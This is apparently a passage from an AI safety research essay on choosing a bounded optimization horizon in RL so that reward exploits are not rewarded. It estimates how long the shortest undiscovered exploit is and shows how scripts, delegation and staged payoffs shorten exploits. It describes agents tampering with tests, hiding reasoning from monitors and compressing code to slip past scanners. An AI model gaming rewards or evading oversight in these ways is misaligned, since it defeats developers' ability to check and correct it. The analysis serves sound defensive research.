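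Step counts also include wasted actions. With the scaffold Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls were exact repeats of an earlier call in the same run, and one agent made the same call 877 times in a row. Hours and days are even harder to convert into steps, because the conversion depends on how fast the model runs and how long its programs take. If many agents work at the same time, a day can contain thousands of actions, and one agent may set up an exploit that earns reward for another.

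### From the length of a run to the delay

An optimization horizon is long enough to reward an exploit if it spans the steps from the first action that serves only the exploit to the payoff. The number of steps before that action doesn't matter.

In the Kubernetes run, the agent changed its plan after about 25 steps. If the whole attempt took 30 to 40 steps and the score arrived with the last one, the part that served only the exploit took 5 to 15 steps. Had the exploit succeeded, a horizon of that length would have been enough to reward all of those steps. A developer who looked only at the length of the run might think that k = 20 was safe, even though it would be long enough to reward the whole exploit.

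The training environment determines whether the steps spent searching count as part of the setup. If every episode contains the same weakness, the model can learn where it is and skip the search in later episodes. If the weakness moves between episodes, the agent has to search each time, so the search is a necessary part of the exploit. Even then, the agent often doesn't need reward from the exploit to learn to search. Agents also read files and run tests for legitimate reasons, so an overseer will usually approve of these actions. Training with a short horizon can therefore encourage an agent to look around, and then reward it for using a weakness it happens to find.

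Searching counts towards the delay mainly when it reduces reward and has no honest use, such as when an agent reads files unrelated to the task or repeatedly tests the grader.

An agent may also set up an exploit earlier than it has to. If it changes a testing tool at step 10 and submits its work at step 500, the delay in that run is 490 steps, but another agent could make the same change just before submitting. The length of a successful run is therefore only an upper limit on the horizon its exploit needs, and the length of a failed run doesn't set any limit.

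Researchers could get closer to the true delay by applying the idea behind the frozen-model test to individual actions. They would replay a successful run, replace one action at a time with an honest one, and check whether the undeserved reward disappears. The setup starts at the earliest action that the exploit needs and that has no honest use. They would then move this action as close to the payoff as possible and check that the exploit still works. The successful runs collected by Bercovich and colleagues would suit this test because each comes with the task on which the exploit worked.

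## How could the shortest undiscovered exploit be estimated?

To choose k, a developer would want to know the minimum setup length, which is the smallest required horizon among exploits the overseer would not catch. The definition excludes the others because the overseer can score them lower. Including them would often make the minimum 1, because many environments have a single-step exploit. The minimum depends on the overseer as well as the environment, so a developer who changes the overseer has to estimate it again.

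The shortest known exploit gives only an upper bound on the minimum required horizon. Suppose a team knows of exploits with required horizons of 12, 15 and 22, and sets the optimization horizon k to 11. If there is also an undiscovered exploit with a required horizon of 7, training can reward it. Setting k = 11 leaves no safety margin, because it is the longest horizon that excludes all the known exploits.

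No one seems to have published an estimate of how required horizons are distributed among reward exploits, or where the lower end lies. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage within it. They expect this to be a strong constraint "with uncertain size" for strongly superhuman agents. But methods exist for parts of the problem, and software testers have long had to estimate how many faults they have missed.

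### Searching every possibility

In a small environment, a computer can find the minimum exactly. The designer first writes a second score that marks undeserved reward, as in Camera Dropbox. The computer then works out the best behaviour for k = 1, runs it from every starting position and checks for undeserved reward. It repeats this for k = 2, k = 3 and so on until the exploit appears. It can't safely skip values of k, because the best behaviour can change more than once as k grows. If several behaviours tie for best, it has to check them all, since the exploit may appear in only one.

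Camera Dropbox has fewer than 5,000 arrangements of the agent and its two boxes, so searching them takes little time. A language model has far too many possible answers to search this way.

A planning program can search for short exploits without computing the best behaviour. Breadth-first search looks at everything the agent can reach in one step, then in two steps, and so on, so the first exploit it finds is one of the shortest. Bounded model checking, a technique for verifying software and hardware, uses a logic solver to check whether a system can reach a forbidden state within n steps. A negative answer proves that no such path exists in the model of the system.

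To apply this to exploits, the designer would define undeserved reward as the forbidden state. The search should start from every situation that honest work can lead to, because some of them may be only a few steps from an exploit. If the setup earns nothing by itself, training can favour it only when the horizon k reaches the payoff, so k must be at least the length of the shortest path. Training may favour the setup at a smaller k if it also earns reward along the way.

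The proof depends on the model's accuracy. If the real grader has a bug that the designer's model leaves out, the search won't find the exploit that uses the bug.

### Searching with an agent

For larger environments, a developer can instruct a capable agent to get undeserved reward within a budget of, say, 50 steps, and then lower the budget. Each success lowers the upper bound on the length of the shortest exploit. A failure shows little, because the agent may have overlooked a shorter exploit. Desai and colleagues used adversarial agents in a similar way to vet their benchmark, though they aimed to find exploits rather than measure their length.

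A tight budget can distort the search. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes agents trained to look for security weaknesses in simulated systems. When training included a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, the agents often tried familiar exploits before they had evidence that these would work, and they did worse on new scenarios. It is better to let the agent explore without a limit and restrict only the final run, in which it carries out what it found.

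The developer can also cut down a working exploit by removing steps or replacing them with honest ones, then replaying it as they would to find its true delay. They keep each change that leaves the payoff intact and stop when no further single change would. If the outcome is partly random, they need to replay each version several times.

Suppose removing actions one at a time reduces a twelve-step exploit to seven steps. Seven is then an upper bound on the shortest exploit, but the minimum could be lower, because this method can't find a version that replaces three commands with one script, or an exploit that uses a different weakness.

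### Planting exploits of known length

When agents search for exploits, a developer can't tell from the search how many they missed. To find out, the developer could plant exploits that need horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 in different versions of an environment, train on each version with different values of k, and record when the agent learns the exploit. The version of Camera Dropbox in which the agent needs up to three boxes to block the camera is close to this setup.

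Planted exploits can also test a red team, the people or agents who look for weaknesses. If the team finds eight of ten planted exploits that need a horizon of 5, it probably misses about a fifth of similar ones. With only ten exploits, though, the 95% confidence interval for the share it finds runs from 44% to 97%. The estimate applies to natural exploits only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

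Difficulty matters a lot in the experiments that Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small language model on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Judges of this kind sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before RL, the researchers planted 14 kinds of worthless answer by adding them to the small model's fine-tuning examples.

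They predicted which kind the model would exploit first from what they call its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here N is the number of answers the model writes per training update, p̂ is how often it writes this kind of answer before RL, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded exploits per update at the start of training. Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. The kind of exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

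Without planting, the model produced these answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and none took hold in control runs of 300 updates. In the main comparison, kinds of answer that made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples took hold in none of 112 opportunities, and kinds that made up 4% took hold in seven of 112. When these exploits didn't take hold, it was because the model produced them too rarely. A short horizon couldn't have prevented them, because they all need only one step.

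Longer exploits are probably even rarer. With 256 answers per update, an answer that the model writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. If an exploit needs two unusual actions, each with an independent 4% chance, its exposure at the same acceptance rate is only 0.25. In the main runs, nothing with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. An agent might therefore fail to learn a planted two-step exploit even when the horizon is long enough.

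A test with planted exploits needs a comparison run of equal length with ordinary RL, in which the agent does learn the exploit. Heath's short Camera Dropbox runs lacked this comparison. Task difficulty should also stay the same, because Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where the model's other answers usually failed and an accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much weight in training.

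*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses another control. Its environment has 103 programming problems whose tests are deliberately wrong, along with known weaknesses, such as letting a program exit before the tests run. A correct solution should fail these tests, so a pass is a strong sign of an exploit. The researchers also trained models on a copy of the environment with all the weaknesses fixed.

### Why the known exploits are a skewed sample

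If researchers collected the exploits they had found and measured their required horizons, the result would differ from the true distribution in several ways.

Desai and colleagues stopped their agents after two to ten hours, so their data could not include exploits that take longer. This makes exploits look shorter on average, but it does little harm when the aim is to find the minimum. It also overstates the share of short exploits, which errs on the side of caution.

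But a time limit can also hide short exploits that start late. In one of their runs, the agent did not decide to cheat until step 1,505. A limit of 1,000 steps would have ended the run before that attempt, however few steps the bypass took.

Subtle exploits often go unrecorded. The minimum setup length concerns exploits that the overseer misses, so researchers need another way to find them, such as hidden tests. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) includes six toy environments in which each exploit has one version that a monitor detects and one that it misses. Penalizing the detected version did not suppress the undetected one, so someone who relied on the monitor would count too few exploits. It is hard to know how this undercount affects the estimated length, because a subtle exploit may be a long plan or a single change of tone in a loan summary.

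Searches also find easy exploits first. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, an exploit that took hold crowded out the others, so each run revealed only one or two. Sixty runs could therefore mostly find the same one. To find others, a developer can block each known exploit and search again. When the researchers blocked the exploit that had appeared first, a different one replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 to 20 updates later.

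A long search that finds no short exploits is not necessarily reassuring, because short exploits can be hard to find. Fewer steps mean fewer chances to go wrong, but a one-step exploit that depends on an obscure command an agent almost never tries may be harder to find than a ten-step exploit made up of ordinary actions.

A stronger agent may find a different set of exploits. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model with more RL training, and found that R1-Zero exploited the same tasks far more often. Exploits collected from the weaker model would be a poor guide to what the stronger one can do.

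The mix of exploits can even change during a single training run. In three of the six runs in which Lyu and colleagues had planted only two exploits, the model first adopted one and later switched to the other, which the judge accepted more often. A sample from the model before training would have given too much weight to the first exploit.

### What 60 exploits can establish

Suppose a team has found 60 exploits independently, and none has a required horizon shorter than k. Let q be the share of shorter exploits in the population the search draws from. The chance of finding no shorter one in n draws is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

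$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 60 exploits, the approximation gives 3/60, or 5%, and the exact value is slightly lower.

| Exploits found, none shorter than k | Upper bound on the share of shorter ones |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This limits how common shorter exploits are among those that this search tends to find, but it doesn't show that there are none. If the true share is 1%, a team that found 60 exploits would still see no shorter one about 55% of the time. The share is also weighted by how easily this search finds each exploit, so an exploit that makes up one in 10,000 of its finds hardly affects the share, even if another agent would find it at once.

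The 60 exploits also have to be independent. If they come from only six tasks, and all ten runs on each task find the same exploit, there are only six independent observations and the upper bound is 39%.

Whether a small share matters depends on how often the agent tries exploits during training. If it tries them in 10,000 episodes, a 5% share would mean about 500 attempts at a shorter exploit, and a 0.1% share would mean about ten. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, an exploit earned reward between 234 and 804 times before it took hold, so 500 successful attempts could be enough for a shorter exploit to take hold, but ten probably wouldn't be. Those counts come from one small model and single-step exploits, so they are only a rough guide.

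### Estimating undiscovered faults

Software testers face a similar problem when a program has run for weeks without a failure. Many use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest. Each input is like an animal, and the behaviour it triggers, such as a particular crash, is its species. The number of species seen only once or twice gives an idea of how many are still undiscovered.

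The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. If f₁ species have appeared exactly once in n observations, the chance that the next observation belongs to a new species is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses this chance to measure the risk that remains when testing stops. Böhme tested several such estimates by running a popular fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based on earlier results instead of drawing them independently.

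A team could sort its 60 exploits into kinds in the same way. If 12 kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next exploit is of a new kind would be about 20%. However, this is very uncertain with a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{n}}$$

For 60 exploits this is 67 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless. Even with 6,000 exploits it is still almost 7 points.

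The estimate also covers new exploits of any length. If no known exploit is shorter than k, any shorter one must be a new kind, so the chance of a shorter one is at most the chance of a new kind. But the simple bound of 3/n is already tighter.

Species methods are more useful for judging how many kinds of exploit are missing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which adapts these methods to machine learning, mentions a lower bound by the statistician Anne Chao. If f₁ kinds appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the lower bound on the number of unseen kinds is f₁²/(2f₂). With 12 kinds seen once and six seen twice, this suggests that at least 12 more remain, but it gives no information about their length.

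Such estimates are hard to check on real programs because, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out, nobody can determine from the code alone how much of a program a test could ever reach. A developer has the same difficulty with natural exploits, but can check the estimates against exploits planted deliberately.

Developers also rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They keep checking the results and stop when the bound looks good, which makes a bound like 3/n too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that remains valid no matter when the developer stops.

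It works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level u. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda(u - Z)$$

where Z is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. As long as the true chance is at least u, the game doesn't favour the gambler, who then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. Once the gambler does reach it, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below u. With u = 0.05 and λ = 1, this takes 62 tests in a row without a new failure, close to the 60 from the simple bound. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that failures early in testing don't ruin the gambler.

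Li and colleagues tried it on a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the upper bound on the chance of a new failure below 10%. When an imperfect automatic labeller did some of the labelling, they needed only 896 verified labels, but 8,943 sessions.

A developer could apply this method to exploits by counting as failures only the exploits that need a horizon shorter than k and that the overseer missed. The method requires someone to recognize these failures reliably, at least in a random sample of sessions. It also requires test conditions that match those the system will later operate in, or differ from them in a known way. This is hard in RL, because training changes the agent and makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. A bound based on the agent before training may not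 hold even a few hundred updates later.

Li and colleagues also point out that their bound does not account for how much harm a failure does. Knowing that an exploit is rare does little to reassure a developer who fears a single very damaging one.

### Forecasting from near misses

The methods so far only count whether an exploit occurred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring how likely a behaviour was, even if it didn't occur. They estimate the probability p that a given query leads a model to show a certain behaviour, and convert it to a score:

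$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

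For exploits, each query would be a task, and the behaviour would be earning undeserved reward within k steps of the first setup action. If an agent does this once in 1,000 attempts at a task, a single attempt will almost certainly miss it, but 10,000 attempts would give a usable estimate of its probability. The developer could then forecast the highest probability across a set of tasks 100 times as large. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a sampling method that could estimate the probabilities of behaviour too rare to measure by repetition.

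Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, an assumption that again fails if training changes the agent. They also acknowledge that a fit to only ten values depends heavily on which queries are in the test set. The developer also has to define the behaviour in advance. A hidden test of the finished work could define it without naming a specific exploit, but would miss any exploit that also passes the test.

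Extrapolating from the lengths themselves may be unreliable. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) does something similar for software, using a sample of test results to estimate the largest difference in resource use that further testing could reveal. But required horizons are small whole numbers that can't go below 1, and a short exploit may use a completely different weakness from the long ones. A developer could fit a smooth curve to exploits that take 12 to 40 steps and still miss a two-step exploit that exists only because someone left the answer key in a readable folder.

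## How can an exploit be fitted into fewer steps?

An exploit's required horizon can fall over time. The agent may become able to do more within one step, hand work to other agents, or find a quicker way to cheat. It may also start with part of the setup already in place, or collect some of the reward along the way. An optimization horizon that was once too short for the exploit to earn reward may then be long enough.

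### Larger actions

Many language model agents call one tool at a time and read each result before they choose the next call. With programmatic tool calling, the model instead writes a script that makes many calls, and it sees only what the script prints. Anthropic's *programmatic tool calling* documentation gives the example of checking whether 20 employees kept to their budgets. Making one call at a time takes 20 exchanges with the model. A single script can look up all 20 employees, go through thousands of expense items and return only those who overspent.

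Under the definition in *MONA*, the whole script is one step, because the model has nothing to react to until the script finishes.

Researchers already use RL to train models to call tools through programs. In *ProgAgent*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on tasks that required this for every tool call. About 82% of the programs contained loops and about 65% contained conditions. During training, the larger model's average reward rose from about 0.50 to 0.70. When the same model was trained with direct tool calls, its average reward rose only from 0.08 to 0.15.

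Developers therefore have a good reason to allow large actions, and may have a reason to restrict them only loosely. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared direct calls, programs limited to an approved list of tools, and agents that could run any command. The programs used fewer tokens than direct calls for similar or slightly better results, but the unrestricted agents beat the programs on both quality and cost. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a reward for packing calls together, in which the model earns 0.5 if it averages enough calls per round, compared with 1 for a correct final answer.

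Fitting an exploit into fewer steps affects the choice of k. In the earlier gridworld example, horizons from 3 to 6 favour the honest route over the exploit. Now suppose the agent can put several moves into one call, and each call counts as one step, while each move still carries a penalty of 0.01.

| Moves per call | Honest delivery | Exploit deliveries | Horizons that favour the honest route |
|---|---|---|---|
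| 1 | call 3 | calls 5 and 7 | 3 to 6 |
| 2 | call 2 | calls 3 and 4 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | call 1 | calls 2 and 3 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | call 1 | both in call 2 | 1 |
| 5 or 6 | call 1 | calls 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 7 or more | call 1 | both in call 1 | none |

With two moves per call and a horizon of k = 3, the exploit's first call receives a credit of 0.94 and the honest first call receives 0.97. At k = 4, the horizon includes the exploit's second box, which raises the exploit's credit to 1.93. A developer who chose k = 5 when each call made a single move would now be rewarding the exploit without having changed k.

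Once seven moves fit into one call, the agent can write the whole exploit as a single script. Even at k = 1, that script gets 1.93, compared with 0.97 for the honest script. The overseer would have to score the honest script more than 0.96 higher to offset this difference. Ordinary RL would require the same margin, so the short horizon no longer helps.

In the table, both routes shrink at the same rate. In real tasks the exploit may shrink more, because honest work often requires the agent to read a result and think about it, while making up a file does not. If the exploit fitted into one script and the honest route still took three calls, training without approval would favour the exploit at every horizon.

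### Delegation

An agent can also save steps by delegating work to other agents. In many multi-agent systems, a main agent called the orchestrator splits a task and passes the parts to subagents. *AOrchestra* (2026) treats each delegation as a single tool call. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) estimates that six orchestrator steps correspond to 20 to 30 steps by a single agent, or about three to five per orchestrator step.

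The ratio can be much higher. In the setting of *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator often receives a response from a subagent only after dozens of steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a report by the company Moonshot that its Kimi K2.6 system can coordinate 300 subagents over 4,000 steps, though nobody has independently verified these figures.

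In such a system, the meaning of k depends on whose steps the developer counts. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Everything a subagent does is then part of the environment's response to one instruction. Suppose a subagent raises its score by tampering with a test, and the reward arrives with the subagent's result. With k = 1, training reinforces the instruction that led to the tampering, even if the subagent took 40 steps to do it. The orchestrator only has to learn which instructions bring high scores, so it doesn't need to plan the exploit.

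Training the subagents with a short horizon of their own would remove their incentive for long setups. But a subagent might already have learned to exploit tests in earlier training, and the orchestrator would still get credit for using that habit.

Filan's "opaque optimizer", a company or computer program whose methods the overseer can't follow, is an extreme case of delegation. Launching it takes one step, and it does the rest. If the overseer approves the launch because the optimizer will probably meet its target, the reward for the exploit arrives immediately, so the required horizon is 1. The horizon was also 1 in the loan task when a frozen model's decision served as approval.

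Filan considers a rule against approving any action that creates another optimizer. He doubts overseers could apply it, because so many things are optimizers, and he says even talking with friends is a bit like making one.

### Better search

Larger actions and delegation reduce the minimum number of steps needed to set up an exploit. Better search leaves that minimum unchanged and only helps the agent find exploits closer to it, though the shortest exploit known beforehand may turn out to have been much longer than the minimum.

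In the gridworld example, suppose a more capable agent finds a way to deliver the two boxes at steps 4 and 5 instead of 5 and 7. The exploit's first move then receives 0.96 in credit at k = 4, just below the honest route's 0.97, and 1.95 at k = 5. The honest route still scores higher only at horizons of 3 and 4. If the agent can also put two moves into each call, the honest route scores higher only at k = 2.

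A capable agent may also find a quicker honest route, which lets the developer shorten the horizon. If the honest delivery moved from step 3 to step 2, horizons from 2 to 4 would favour it over the new exploit. The danger is greatest when the agent can still shorten the exploit but not the honest task.

Newer models also tend to be better at writing scripts. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tasks with chains of 2 to 20 function calls, each depending on the one before. They compared writing a single script with making one call per turn. Claude Sonnet 5 got 96% of the chains right with a script and 81% without. The older GPT-4.1 got 40% right with a script and 98% without, because the way it wrote line breaks made its scripts fail.

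Overall, scripts did better for six models and worse for seven, though the results for individual models are uncertain because there were only 52 chains. But Patel and colleagues report that the advantage of scripts grew with chain length, reaching 18.8 percentage points for chains of 12 or more calls.

RL can also teach a model to solve tasks by writing programs. Before training, the larger of Li and colleagues' models solved 3.8% of the tasks in one benchmark when it had to write programs and 12.4% when it made direct calls. After separate versions were trained on each method, the one that wrote programs solved 45.6% and the one that made direct calls solved 29.7%. A developer who measures the length of exploits before training may therefore overestimate how many steps the trained model will need.

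### Setup left over from earlier work

Sometimes the agent can skip part of the setup because it is already done. It might find a changed test file, a saved password or notes on how the grader works. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes systems that carry information only within one task from those that keep it across tasks and sessions. Such leftovers are more likely in systems that keep information across tasks.

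Even within one episode, an agent may be able to build on earlier steps. *I-PTC* (2026) describes a notebook-style environment that stays active between turns. If the agent writes a function in such a notebook at step 10, it can still run that function at step 200 with a one-line call.

Suppose that in the gridworld example an earlier episode has left a box closer to the camera. Each setup move that the agent no longer has to make brings both deliveries of the exploit forward by one step:

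- With one move saved, horizons from 3 to 5 favour the honest route.
- With two moves saved, only k = 4 does, because the two routes get equal credit at k = 3.
- With three moves saved, no horizon does.

Training doesn't encourage the agent to leave these things behind for a later episode, because neither ordinary RL nor RL with a bounded horizon credits an action for reward in another episode. The leftovers come from honest work, accidents or other agents, but training can still reward an agent for using them.

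Developers can prevent an agent from using leftover files and data from earlier training episodes by resetting the environment. Li and colleagues recreate the database and files at the start of each episode and keep the episodes separate. Resetting doesn't erase what the model has learned, such as where to find a weakness. And an agent that keeps its files and memory after deployment may encounter leftovers that never occurred in training.

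### Payoffs in stages

A long exploit can have a short required horizon if it earns some reward along the way. Suppose honest work earns 0.1 per step, or 1.2 over 12 steps, and a 12-step exploit earns 1.6. If the whole 1.6 arrives at step 12, the required horizon is 12. At k = 11, the exploit's first action gets no credit, while honest work gets 1.1.

Suppose the exploit earns 0.4 at each of steps 3, 6, 9 and 12. A horizon of 3 is enough, because the agent earns 0.4 every three steps instead of the 0.3 it would earn otherwise. It learns all 12 steps, although no action gets credit for rewards more than two steps later. If the last step also brought an undeserved reward of 100, the agent would collect that too, even though training never linked the early steps to that reward.

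The required horizon therefore depends on how long the agent has to wait before later reward makes up for each sacrifice. The full length of the exploit matters only if all the reward comes at the end.

Exploits that earn reward in fewer steps could become more common as developers reward agents more often. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and found that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by adding feedback on individual steps. The effect on exploits depends on where that feedback comes from. An overseer who judges each step as it is taken can score the first stage of an exploit lower than honest work. But if the feedback comes from an automatic check, such as the number of tests passed so far, an exploit that fools the check can earn reward at every stage.

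### What an agent can't put into one step

An agent has to end a step when its next action depends on a response that it can't predict or handle in code. In Patel and colleagues' experiments, the functions returned no real data, and the models worked out the intermediate values themselves. Real tools are less predictable. *I-PTC* points out that a model writing the whole program in advance may have to start again if it was wrong about how a tool works or what it returns.

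On tasks in a web browser, a model may have to look at the current page before it can decide what to do next. Li and colleagues report that their models went back to making one call at a time in such cases. Of the larger model's programs, 40.7% contained only a single tool call, with no loops, conditions or filtering of the output.

This limit weakens over repeated episodes. In its first episode, an agent may have to list the files in a folder, open one of them and then decide what to do. If every later episode has the same files, the agent already knows what it will find and can combine these steps into one script. A script can also specify what to do for each of several possible responses. It can call another language model to interpret a response, as in Recursive Language Models, an earlier system that Li and colleagues describe.

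Steps that depend on another person's decision are harder to skip. Under the rules in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), an agent may take a destructive action only after the user confirms a proposal. If the software enforces this, the agent can't put the proposal and the action into the same script, because the user has to answer in between. But if the user confirms everything, the rule adds only one step.

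Waiting for a scheduled check may not add many steps either. Suppose an exploit earns reward only after a check that runs at midnight. An agent that has to keep working until then may take hundreds of steps, but one that can wait may take only one. A time limit on each command would add some steps, but an agent that can wait for an hour at a time would need only a few. An orchestrator that waits for a subagent also uses one step, no matter how long the subagent takes.

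If n unavoidable responses come between the first setup action and the payoff, the exploit takes at least n + 1 steps. Unless the exploit earns reward or approval earlier, its required horizon is also at least n + 1, however much the agent can do in each script.

### Are compressed exploits easier to see?

The horizon no longer excludes an exploit that has shrunk to one step, but the overseer might still catch it if, as Farquhar and colleagues argue, single-step exploits are often easier to detect. Lindner's explanation to Filan was that, with steps of a fixed size, a model has far more ways to trick an overseer in ten steps than in one. Over many steps, it can also move into situations that people don't understand.

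This is a good argument for judging one small step at a time, but it doesn't apply when a model packs ten steps into one script. The script can contain all the same actions, so the model keeps most of its options.

Packing has one advantage for the overseer, who sees the setup and the payoff together. In the test-writing task, a grader who received the tests and the program in one message could see immediately that the tests are identical and that the program works only for those tests.

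Farquhar and colleagues suspect that several steps are usually harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because the agent can react to what happens in between. They add that very long single steps are also very hard to evaluate. A long script with conditions has both problems, because it can react to results as it runs. With ten independent yes-or-no conditions, it can run in 1,024 different ways. An overseer has to consider all of them when reading the script beforehand, but only the one that happened when reading the log afterwards.

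The log may also be incomplete. *HyperTool* (2026) describes how chains of calls inside a block of code "hide intermediate procedural states from the main reasoning trace". In the experiments of Li and colleagues, direct calls put about 30,000 tokens of tool output per episode into the model's context, while programs put in fewer than 20,000 by the end of training. A monitor that reads only this context would miss whatever the programs didn't print.

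Better records can solve this part of the problem. The system in *Small agents should know what their tools do* returns a separate result for each call, even when the model submits several at once. A checker then replays the calls to see whether they followed the rules, such as reading something before changing it. But an agent that copies answers from an answer file into its own work would break none of these rules. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) also calls for records that others can replay, and for checks on what each tool call may do.

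An exploit's length doesn't determine how easy it is to spot. The fake compiler that Zhao and colleagues found was long but easy to recognize, while the hints in the loan summaries were short and the monitor missed them. Packing an exploit into fewer steps helps the overseer most when each part looks harmless alone but suspicious next to the others.

It can also give the agent a reason to hide the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that sends out malicious software while a monitor scans its code. With ordinary RL, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They expect an agent trained with MONA would not, because compressing the code wouldn't earn more approval. This reasoning works if the benefit of fooling the scanner comes in a later step. If one script hides the code, gets past the scanner and collects the reward, then even training with k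 = 1 rewards the hiding.

The studies of programmatic tool calling compare accuracy and cost but don't measure how well an overseer can spot cheating in a script. Researchers could test this with the exploits that Bercovich and colleagues collected. They could write each exploit both as a single script and as a series of separate calls, mix both versions with honest runs of similar length, and compare how many of each version the same overseer catches.

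## How should k be chosen when the shortest exploit is unknown?

A developer who doesn't know the minimum setup length can still ask how much damage an agent could do in a given number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely below the size at which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. For a weak agent, even a long step may meet this condition.

A developer can treat step size and the horizon k as almost the same choice. Ten steps of one tool call each do about as much as one step that runs a script of ten calls, so either lowering k or shrinking the step shortens the span that training rewards.

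They also want designers to make a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. This limit can differ from the limit on damage. An overseer may be able to understand a short script fully, but only get to it after it has deleted a database. A long mathematical argument may do no damage but be too hard to check. Designers have to keep each step within the smaller limit.

Lindner gave Filan a similar rule, which is to choose the largest time step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't recover from. For example, an overseer could stop an agent after an hour of a research task and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. At one tool call every 30 seconds, that hour is a block of 120 steps, far longer than the horizons that were safe in the gridworld.

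To find the limit, Lindner suggests working out what a model could do in a given time and testing how well the oversight works over different horizon lengths. He expects arguments to show that oversight is safe up to some length, and only tests to suggest that it is safe for a range of longer horizons. How far to go into this longer range is a trade-off.

### Do today's systems need a short horizon?

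In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised more monitoring first. They thought the possible damage was limited, and that developers could probably detect and patch exploits before they caused catastrophic harm. They expected their advice to change once models could copy themselves or developers could no longer detect or patch important exploits.

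They make an exception for safety properties where a developer can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. After the loan experiment, they warn that developers who train a current system on a monitor's score should avoid full-horizon RL unless those developers can tolerate hidden reasoning.

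In June 2026, Shah, *MONA*'s senior author, told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that RL episodes currently lasted a week at most. He expected such training to produce models that grab short-term reward, not models with ambitious long-term goals. He stressed that these were his own opinions. Episode length limits k, but at one step every 30 seconds, a week-long episode has about 20,000 steps, more than enough for any exploit described so far.

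The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, describes a progression from simple tricks to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks. Shah and his co-authors still do not seem to have publicly revised their advice on current systems.

The attack weakens their premise that possible damage is limited, because the agents reached a company outside the test. It is weaker evidence about whether a shorter horizon would have helped. The agents attacked during a test, so the horizon matters only if earlier training had taught them the habits behind the attack.

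### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule shows how these judgements affect k. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published method. Let B(k) be the benefit of training with horizon k, H the harm from an undetected exploit, and F(k) the probability that the environment contains such an exploit with a required horizon of at most k. The developer chooses the k that maximizes

$$B(k) - H\,F(k)$$

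The last three columns of the table give this value for three levels of harm.

| k | B(k) | F(k) | H = 20 | H = 100 | H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.05 | 39 | 35 | **15** |
| 2 | 60 | 0.10 | 58 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 75 | 0.20 | 71 | **55** | −25 |
| 8 | 85 | 0.40 | 77 | 45 | −115 |
| 16 | 90 | 0.60 | **78** | 30 | −210 |

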